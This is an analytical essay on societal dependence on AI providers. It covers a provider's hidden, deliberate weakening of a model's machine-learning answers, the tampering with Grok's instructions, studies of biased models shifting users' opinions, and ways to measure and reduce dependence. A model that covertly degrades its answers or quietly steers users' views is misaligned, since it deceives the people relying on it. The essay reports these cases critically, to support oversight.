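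Those small numbers are averages across all customers. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have received deliberately weakened answers. These organisations probably send far more requests than most customers, so the true share was likely lower. For a university group that trains models, the weakened answers could still have affected a substantial part of its work.

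Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter, as it did for biology, and suspected that the company was protecting its lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried. Goldman also found that the critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic.

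Perhaps the best argument against the policy comes from the blogger thezvi, who largely sympathises with the company. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he says he thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help its rivals. But he argues that a hidden limit also harms many people whose requests it never affects, because anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning now has to wonder whether it was sabotage. He would prefer a visible filter, even if it caught ten times as many requests. A researcher who is told that Fable's help has been limited can take her question elsewhere. Otherwise, she may spend a week on a bad design or conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

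Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the release. It apologised, called the hidden limit "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to pass flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, but warned that the visible filter would stop more harmless requests. It rewrote that part of the system card on 11 June, a day before the American export controls took Fable offline. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction itself.

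According to the card, early prototypes of the hidden limit made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase that distress. A company that secretly weakens a model on one subject may not be able to predict what else it will damage.

As thezvi also points out, every provider shapes its models in ways that users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid violent or sexual material. A user who asks for a violent story can notice that the result is tame, but a programmer can't tell that a training script is worse than the one the model could have written.

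Contracts do little to prevent this. In their service agreements, providers usually guarantee that a model will be available for a certain share of the time, but seldom guarantee the quality of its answers. Laws against misleading customers are more relevant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives buyers about a product, and the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But Anthropic had described the limit publicly, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, so it could have argued that it had deceived nobody.

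### Why users rarely notice

Outsiders learned about the hidden limit because Anthropic published it. They might not have found it by watching their results, because a model's success rate varies from week to week and a modest fall looks like normal variation.

Suppose the ministry's model has been completing 80% of its tasks acceptably and the rate falls to 75%. The officials want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the usual 5% significance) and catches a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, the number of tasks they need in each period is:

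n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090. The officials would need that many tasks from before the change and as many from after it, all of comparable difficulty. Someone would also have to judge whether each answer was acceptable.

| Success rate after the change (80% before) | Tasks needed in each period | Time after the change, at 20 tasks a week |
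|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 | 4 weeks |
| 70% | About 290 | 15 weeks |
| 75% | About 1,090 | A little over a year |
| 79% | About 25,600 | About 25 years |

Most offices would give up long before they had collected enough tasks for the third row, and the provider would probably replace the model before they finished.

The officials could use fewer tasks by saving a fixed set and running it again. If 9% of the tasks got worse and 4% got better, which is also a net fall of five points, about 400 would be enough. But they would have to start before the change, because they can't go back and test the old model afterwards. A limit on a single subject is even harder to detect because it barely changes the average. If Fable normally succeeded at 80% of requests but had failed every one in the affected 0.03% of traffic, its overall success rate would have dropped to 79.976%. Detecting that drop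 would take about 44 million tasks in each period.

Even providers, who handle very large numbers of requests, can be slow to notice a fault. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records that a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for almost a month in 2025 before Anthropic fixed it. The bug was unintentional, but to a user such an accident looks the same as a deliberate limit. When people suspect sabotage, the cause will often be a bug or ordinary chance.

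### The dispute over Fable 5's return

Users sometimes can't agree on what happened even when a change looks too big to miss. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, a testing group called BridgeMind claimed that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for tidying up existing code from 73.6 to 38.4. "This is not the model that got banned," the group wrote. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that no one had independently verified the results and that Anthropic had not responded publicly.

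BridgeMind blamed the new cyber filter, and part of its complaint is undisputed, because Anthropic had warned that the filter would send more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. If BridgeMind's scores are roughly pass rates, a few dozen tasks would be more than enough to rule out bad luck.

But a switch to Opus should not lower the score that much. In Anthropic's own pre-release tests, Fable fell back to Opus in about a fifth of the runs on a set of programming tasks and still scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for the unrestricted Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus alone. Even if the new filter had sent every one of BridgeMind's debugging tasks to Opus, a score of 25.9 would be surprising. The group's software may have counted refusals as failures, which had already sharply lowered Fable's score on the science questions. Alternatively, BridgeMind's tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus, or Anthropic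 may have changed something else.

Choosing between these explanations would require a record of which model answered each task, the unfiltered model for comparison, and the July version of the filter. BridgeMind could publish the record. Only Anthropic has the unfiltered model and the July filter, and it can adjust the filter at any time, so a later test might not show what users got in July.

### Whether models can move opinions

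Hidden changes to a model can waste people's time by making its code worse, but they could also shift what millions of people believe by changing its political views. There is now good evidence that models can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is harder to dismiss than an answer on a survey.

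*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and suitable instructions increased it by up to 27%. Providers can use both methods, because they train the models and can attach instructions to every request. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

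In these experiments the model's task was to argue, but an official who wants a paragraph tidied up hasn't asked for an argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested something closer to her situation. In that study, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards it. In a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants didn't notice the bias, and that warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

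Participants in such experiments took the survey soon after writing, so the shift may have faded by the following week. They may also have reported agreeing with what they had just argued in order to seem consistent. But a real assistant would make suggestions every working day, and no experiment has followed people through such long-term use.

This evidence shows what a biased model could do to its users, but not that any provider has biased a model to change public opinion. A model can lean one way by accident, just as different models can share a mistake by accident. The nearest thing to a known case is Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its maker, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok received with each request, and began publishing those instructions.

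Someone inside a provider has changed what a widely used model told people about a political question. Users noticed quickly because the model was answering questions about baseball with comments about South Africa. An instruction to describe one party's tax policy slightly more favorably would be much harder to spot. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried this, though it doesn't suggest that anybody has.

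### Advertising

Providers also have a more ordinary, financial reason to influence answers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, separate them from the answers and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's recommendations. It also promised not to sell users' conversations to advertisers. Anthropic responded by promising to keep Claude free of advertising.

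If OpenAI keeps its promises, a labelled advertisement under an answer is no worse than one beside a search result. The greater risk is that advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers and tested it with 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

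Rules in the US and Europe generally require companies to disclose paid promotion, so a provider that hid it would be taking a legal risk. The rules are less clear about favouring a product without direct payment. Suppose the ministry asks for five suppliers of number-plate cameras and the model leaves out a sixth that competes with one of the provider's investors. Each of the five is a sensible suggestion, so the official has no reason to complain. The sixth company does have a reason, and it could ask the model the same question thousands of times to see how often its name comes up. That makes favouritism easier to detect than a fall in quality, since nobody has to judge whether an answer is right. Detection is harder if the model tailors its answers to each customer, because the company can't see the answers the ministry gets.

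### What restrains providers

The events of 2026 partly support the view that competition and reputation keep providers honest. Customers who objected to the 30-day rule could switch providers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls the rule an unforced error because OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention. OpenAI then announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' text, and Anthropic dropped the rule the next month, less than three months after imposing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The hidden limit lasted two days. Anthropic depends on the goodwill of researchers and programmers because they choose tools for their employers and it hopes to recruit them.

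Engineers would also have to build and maintain any secret policy, and any of them could tell a journalist. A provider caught secretly favouring a political party or a camera company could lose customers worth billions for a small gain. These risks are probably the strongest reason to expect that deliberate, large-scale manipulation is rare, at least where many employees would have to know about it. They give less protection against a change like the one at Grok, which a single person may be able to make.

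Competition and reputation also restrain providers only when people know what the providers are doing. Customers could read the retention rule in their terms, and researchers could read about the hidden limit because Anthropic chose to publish it. The angry response may have taught other companies to disclose less in their system cards. The customers who won back zero retention were large businesses that could take their contracts elsewhere, while people on consumer plans got no such concession.

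Audits could reveal more, but most of today's don't check what customers actually receive. Outside testers such as METR, a research organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5 and its safeguards before release to assess how dangerous the model was. Their results can't show whether the ministry gets the same model in October that the testers saw in June. To check that, an auditor would need the company's records of which model, filters and instructions handled real customers' requests, and would have to check them repeatedly because a provider can change any of the three in an afternoon.

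## How to measure dependence

An audit of a provider's records could establish which model the transport ministry received, but not how badly the ministry would do without it. To find that out, someone has to compare the ministry's work with the models to its work without them. Let Y₁ be a team's output with the models, and Y₀(t) its output at a time t after losing them. Its dependence is then:

D(t) = 1 − Y₀(t)/Y₁

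A value of 0 means that the team does just as well without the models, and 1 means that it produces nothing.

In an invented example, a team wrote 100 reports a year before adopting AI and now writes 150. Just after a withdrawal, it would write at a rate of 85 a year. D is 1 − 85/150, or 0.43, so output falls by 43%. Of the 65 reports lost, 50 are a gain forgone, since the team never managed them without AI. The other 15 are ability lost, because the team used to write them unaided and now can't.

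A team that loses only the gain from the models is back where it started, but one that has also lost ability is worse off than if it had never used them. The 15 reports don't prove that anyone's skills have faded, though, since the team may have let an analyst go or stopped updating the templates it used before.

D also changes with time. If the team relearned its old methods within six months, it would be back to 100 reports a year and D would be 33%. If it hired more people and reached 120 after two years, D would be 20%.

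D depends on how output is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with data on their use of AI. With the newest kind of coding agent, programmers made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) than without AI, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. If they lost AI and their output fell to its level without AI, D would be 64% measured in commits and 23% in releases. Releases are closer to what other people would miss, although some released software has no users.

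Y₁ is fairly easy to measure, because people are already using the models. Y₀ is harder, because it describes work without the models, and most users are not in that situation.

### What usage logs can show

Providers hold the most detailed records of what people ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, used software to classify a large sample of messages. By mid-2025, more than 70% were unrelated to work. Writing was the most common work task, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied. Someone who supplies a draft can presumably still write one, but the messages don't show how good the final version would have been without help.

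Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, separates "automation", where the user hands Claude a task, from "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. Automation was slightly more common in August 2025, but by November augmentation led by 52% to 45%. People's abilities don't change that much in three months, so new features or new users are a more likely cause of the shift.

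The categories of automation and augmentation also match dependence poorly. When an economist has Claude draw a chart that she could draw herself in ten minutes, that counts as automation. When a recruit discusses every step with Claude because he understands none of them, that counts as augmentation, even though he would do much worse without Claude.

Outsiders can count some use of Claude Code because it labels the commits it produces. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this label to collect 7.8 million public commits by 185,517 people over 13 months. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched a different archive and found 886,122 Claude Code commits. The studies covered different periods and used different methods, and their counts differ about ninefold, so a trend in such counts is informative only if researchers keep collecting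 them in the same way.

Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model check about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users had surrendered their judgement, such as letting Claude settle a personal decision and acting on the answer without question. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so a provider can't rely on satisfaction scores to find them.

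Surrendered judgement is hard to measure because it is so rare. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in a thousand, and a classifier catches every case but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations. About half of the flagged conversations would then be false alarms. Even the genuine cases would show reliance rather than dependence.

Public reports of harm are another possible source of evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had three models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused trouble, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of overreliance cases rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share of all incidents stayed roughly the same. The rise may reflect wider use of AI and more reporting, rather than users becoming more careless.

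### Asking people and testing them

Questionnaires are cheap to run and can cover every provider at once. Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) developed a twelve-statement questionnaire called LLM-D12 and tested it on 526 people in Britain. It distinguishes needing a model for tasks and decisions from treating it as a companion, which would have helped sort the complaints about GPT-4o's removal.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier experiment described in METR (2026), experienced programmers took about 20% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it was making them faster. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, and newer ones probably help more, but the programmers' misjudgment is a problem for any questionnaire. Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance is a behavior, not an attitude, and that trusting a system doesn't always mean relying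 on it. An official who says she couldn't do her job without Claude may be right, or she may just be enthusiastic about it.

A test of unaided performance measures Y₀ directly, at least for individuals. The laboratory experiments on skill did this over an hour or so, but a government would want to see whether a profession's ability changes over several years. Suppose it wants to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, which would take a middling analyst from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 42nd. With the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, the number of people to test in each round is:

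n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

If the same people take part in both rounds and their scores correlate at 0.7, about 120 people are enough. Retesting them a week after the first test would also show how much of any loss came from lack of practice, though some would improve just because they knew the test.

Testing individuals doesn't measure how much their organisation depends on AI. Every analyst in a ministry might score as well as ever, but the ministry could still fail without AI because it now employs half as many analysts.

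### When ChatGPT failed during trading hours

People who choose to work without AI may differ in other ways from people who use it, which is one problem with comparing the two groups. An outage avoids this problem because it takes the model away from everybody. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because an event outside people's control does roughly what random assignment would do.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, so investors probably used it to digest information rather than to place orders. The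 fall was also larger for companies that had just released news. A general fault in the market would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examined private individuals' stock trades during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each stock in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. This controls for differences between companies and for the market's usual daily pattern. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements.

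Outages are still not quite random. If ChatGPT tends to fail when many people are using it, and people use it more on busy trading days, trading during outages would otherwise have been unusually high, so the measured fall would be too small. Some investors may also have switched to another model. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, as described by LeCompte, 2026) studies a related question using outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. With three providers, researchers can in principle check whether investors move from one to another.

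Less trading also doesn't show that anyone did worse, which dependence requires. Cheng and colleagues think investors use ChatGPT to trade on better information, and find that its use makes share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* similarly finds that prices absorb information more slowly during outages. But Xiaoxue He found that trading costs fell and prices swung about 9% less during outages, and argues that ChatGPT makes individual investors overreact together. If He is right, the market worked better in some ways without ChatGPT. All three studies support the claim that many investors were using ChatGPT, but they don't yet show whether D for the stock market is positive.

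### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, lasted much longer than any of these outages. To estimate its effect, researchers compared the change in Italian programmers' output with that in neighbouring countries over the same weeks. If Italian output fell by 10% and French output by 4%, they would attribute a fall of about 6% to the ban. This assumes that output in both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

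Kreitmeir and Raschky studied about 8,000 professional programmers when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that output had halved in the first two business days and then recovered. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users on the four working days before the ban and the four after it. It found no significant change in overall output, although Italian programmers closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes).

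Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers, though Kreitmeir and Raschky accept that the tool may simply have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. It estimated that Italian output (commits, new projects and proposed changes to existing projects) fell by 6.4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 10%. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no clear change.

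Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study covering only a few days, which may be too little time for the effect to appear. But their own estimate for the first week of the ban, which covers almost the same days, already shows a fall of 8%. The studies also used different comparison countries, and "less experienced" meant the newest quarter of users in one and roughly the newer half in the other. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether someone was active on a given day, although they report similar results for how much people did. Nobody has reconciled the two studies, so the ban is weak evidence about beginners in either direction.

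The weekly estimates show no trend either. Output was 8%, 3%, 1% and then 7% lower than in the last week before the ban. The loss should have shrunk steadily if programmers were adapting, or grown if unfinished work was piling up. The ups and downs could be due to chance.

The 6.4% fall is also an average over all Italian programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT and those who used location-hiding software to get round the ban. It is the right figure for Italian programming as a whole. If a quarter of the programmers had used ChatGPT and really lost it, the fall among them would have been about 26%, which is the more relevant figure for a firm whose staff all use the tool. Both figures cover the loss of ChatGPT alone, since GitHub Copilot, which completes code, stayed available throughout. The two teams disagree about whether Italians could also use Claude and Google's Bard.

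*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Losing a month's work can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value if it lost a whole month's profit. Investors may have expected a longer ban or further restrictions, in which case the 9% reflects their fears about exposure more than the companies' dependence.

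### Why hours offline can't stand in for months

The evidence from outages of 2026's coding tools is mostly anecdotal. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes a programmer who turned to other tasks when Claude went down, because he thought coding by hand might be slower.

That was sensible, but it makes his dependence hard to measure. Suppose he had planned to spend four hours of the day coding and four on meetings and email, and Claude was down for two. If he answers email then and codes afterwards, his coding output falls by 100% during the outage but is unchanged over the day. If Claude stayed down for a month, he would soon run out of other work to do while he waited.

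A longer withdrawal could therefore do more harm than an outage suggests. But it could also do less, because people would have time to adjust. They have little reason to adjust during an outage, since they expect the service back the same afternoon.

ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and Fable 5 was also new when it was suspended. Studies of the Italian ban therefore mainly measure the gains people missed. A ban of the same length in 2026 could show a larger loss of ability, but finding out would require a government to impose one.

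Public code could support a better study of outages. Researchers could use the labels Claude Code adds to commits to identify heavy users in advance. They could then compare all of those users' commits during the outage of 3 September 2026 and the following two weeks with those of similar programmers who didn't use the tool. If the heavy users caught up within days, they had mostly postponed their work. The labels would miss private code and any programmer who had turned them off.

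### When few people will work without AI

Instead of waiting for an outage, researchers can ask some people to work without AI. METR began a new experiment like this in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools than before. It found that more programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

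Both kinds of refusal make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, or 30% on average. D is also 30%, since without AI she would get 30% less done per hour. If she withholds three of the tasks where AI saves 50%, the average saving on the other seven is about 21%. If a third of the people who are supposed to work without AI use it anyway, as happened in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, the measured effect drops to about 14%. Such an experiment could show dependence falling when it was rising.

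Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusions that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the experiment was only very weak evidence of how much more. METR collected data but did not consider them reliable. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) wrongly says that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

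Refusing to work without AI also doesn't prove that someone would do badly without it. If METR's first experiment was right, its participants would have produced about 20% more without AI, so D would have been about −20%. Some might still have refused to give it up because it made the work more pleasant.

METR is looking for other ways to measure the effect. One possibility is to use the refusals as data by asking how much people would need to be paid to go without AI for a week. If one programmer accepts £100 and another turns down £2,000, the second values AI more, although the amount reflects the comfort of working with AI as well as the output. Another possibility is to give some people an older model instead of no AI. More people would agree to that, but it would measure their dependence on the newest model rather than on AI in general.

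### Who supplies the models

D also says nothing about how many users would lose their model at once if one company failed. For that, economists use a *concentration index*, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Four providers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market give:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of providers' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 when one provider has the whole market and 100 when a hundred providers have equal shares. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

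Xiaoxue He cites an estimate that ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 leading generative AI tools in April 2025. That puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration between about 5,940, if the other 59 tools shared the rest equally, and 6,460, if nearly all of it went to one. More recent figures are less complete. LeCompte reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together hold nearly 80% of the market. Without their individual shares, the index could be anywhere from about 2,100, if the three are equal, to over 6,000, if one holds almost all of that 80%.

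Shares also vary with the kind of work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Claude Code accounts for 50% of the commits credited to AI agents, but the total seems to leave out the 1.1 million commits that the paper credits to GitHub Copilot's agent. Including them lowers Claude Code's share to about 31%. Website traffic is also a flawed measure, because it leaves out the requests that companies' software sends directly to a model.

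The index can understate concentration when the providers share suppliers. Suppose the two largest of the four providers rent all their computers from one cloud company, and the other two each use a different one. The cloud companies' shares are then 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives an index of 5,400, compared with 3,000 for the providers. If all three cloud companies use chips from the same manufacturer, the index for chip manufacturers is 10,000. The first figure, for providers, is relevant to a provider's bankruptcy, the cloud figure to a cloud fault and the chip figure to a blockade of Taiwan.

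The index can also overstate the risk. It treats a ministry with a working account at a second provider the same as one with no fallback. A provider that runs its models on several clouds is harder to knock out than one that rents all its computers from one company, so a government would need to know how each provider divides its work among clouds.

### Indicators a government could collect

Unlike METR, a government employs a lot of people and can require some of them to work without AI for a week. To collect a few figures regularly, it could use this authority and its power to demand data from companies. The costs below are rough and assume that a professional's time costs £400 a day.

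| Indicator | How often | Likely cost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test scores in professions the country can't do without | Every two years | £50,000–160,000 in people's time for each profession, plus marking | People make little effort when nothing depends on the result |
| Output of randomly chosen public offices during a week without AI | Once a year | About £70,000 in lost work for ten teams of eight, if D is 43% | Staff postpone difficult work or secretly use AI |
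| Time essential services need to switch to a fallback, from an actual trial | Once a year | A day or two for each service | The fallback handles a small trial but not a national outage |
| Output of heavy AI users during and after outages | After each major outage | One or two analysts, once the data are in place | Short outages say little about long ones |
| Concentration index for models, clouds and chips | Twice a year | Small for the government, larger for companies that must report | Shares of traffic differ from shares of important work |

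The government should choose the offices and dates for the week without AI by lottery, because managers would otherwise volunteer a quiet week. It should keep measuring the offices' work for two weeks afterwards to catch postponed tasks. A week is still much shorter than the loss of AI access that would worry a government most, and public offices may not resemble private firms.

The measured switching time should include the time staff take to check that the replacement's answers are good enough. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC recommends such checks because a model can answer the same question differently each time. He also thinks AI still mostly speeds up companies' work and is seldom essential to their software. Switching trials would help test this view.

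The test scores and the week without AI are most useful together. If the offices lose 40% of their output that week but unaided scores hold steady, individual skills are probably intact, and the loss comes from doing without AI's productivity gains or from having fewer staff. If scores are falling too, the government has a training problem that a second provider won't fix. It should not tie an office's budget to either result, because managers would have a reason to choose easy tasks or coach staff for the test.

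The first round of tests is the most urgent. A government that starts testing in 2030 can measure changes from then on, but it cannot find out how much its analysts could do without AI in 2026.

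## Ways to reduce the risk, and what they cost

If the transport ministry's analysts were as good as ever but work stopped whenever Claude failed, a second provider would help more than extra training. Reducing one risk can also increase another. If a model can't be taken away from its users, they won't lose access to it, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Practice without AI

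Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand. It encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, such as when the workload is low.

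It is unclear whether the advice worked. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was in a poor position to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Accident figures can't settle the question either, because serious airline accidents are rare and have many causes.

Experiments give a better idea of what to practise. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), found that pilots with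 less recent practice flew less precisely, so physical skill fades too.

If policy analysis works the same way, the ministry's officials need to practise the judgments that the model usually makes for them, because typing their own paragraphs for an afternoon won't help much. They could, for instance, write down a forecast and its main assumptions before they see the model's.

Suppose the ministry would lose 43% of its output without AI, as in the earlier example, and a day of an official's time costs £400. One day a month without AI would then cost about £2,100 a year for each official. That comes to about £413,000 for 200 officials, or about £41,000 if only the 20 who sign off forecasts take part.

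The main objection is that this money is wasted if the models never go away. That is a good argument against making everyone practise, but a weaker one against practice for the 20 who check the model's work, because they use the skill every day. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Park and colleagues tested 20%, but only in a simulation based on little reliable data.

### Exams and tools that ask for an attempt first

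An exam taken without AI gives people a reason to practise without it. ACCA, an international accountancy body, announced in December 2025 that it would stop offering most of its exams remotely from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating. In-person exams need halls and staff, and some candidates have to travel. Exams without AI can also fail people who would do the job well with a model's help. A fairer exam would have two parts, one done unaided and one in which candidates look for errors planted in a model's work, but it would cost more to set and mark.

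Software can also make people think before it helps them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who used an AI's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy thinking also benefited more than others.

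The tutor experiments also gave conflicting results on how far software should hold back its help. Instructing a model to hold back costs almost nothing, so the main obstacle is commercial, because a provider that makes its product more tiresome may lose users to one that doesn't. An employer has more freedom to impose such limits. The ministry could require recruits to submit their own draft before the model shows them one, and let experienced staff work as they like.

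### A second provider and a tested fallback

A second provider protects the ministry only when the two providers fail at different times. Suppose each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² × 8,760 hours). If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a data centre they share, both will be down together for about four and a half hours a year.

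Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and to keep an open-weight model as well. A ministry might reasonably refuse to send draft policy to a company in either country, and would then have to rely more on the open-weight model.

A backup account with a second provider costs little while idle if it charges only for use. Most of the expense is in keeping the backup model ready. If the ministry retests it on 500 past forecasts whenever the provider changes it, and each answer takes ten minutes to check, each retest takes about 11 days' work, or £4,400.

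Johnny Yu of IDC told ITPro that, as far as he knows, neither login credentials nor the state of a conversation carries over to another provider's model. Staff can keep their own copies of prompts and outputs, but would still have to explain a half-finished task to the new model. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia suggests that companies first identify their "minimum viable company", the few services they need to keep operating. The ministry might decide that its traffic-control desk needs a second model within minutes, that its analysts can write without one for a week, and that its internal chatbot can stay offline.

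### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines would keep working if an outage or a foreign government's order cut off a provider's service, but it would be somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's combined index in April, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

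Users may notice a four-month lag. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* argues that the lag is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it closer to eight months. The paper accepts that private testers may have used open models through hosting companies that ran them badly, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

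The lag also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier models. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the lag didn't necessarily grow between July and October. An official who was satisfied with last spring's best model could probably work with an open one today, but an open model might not be enough for a security team facing attackers with newer models.

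The largest open models need a lot of hardware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. They put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, and at the same price per chip, 64 would cost about $2–3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and would also need electricity and people to run the machines. Smaller models are far cheaper. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

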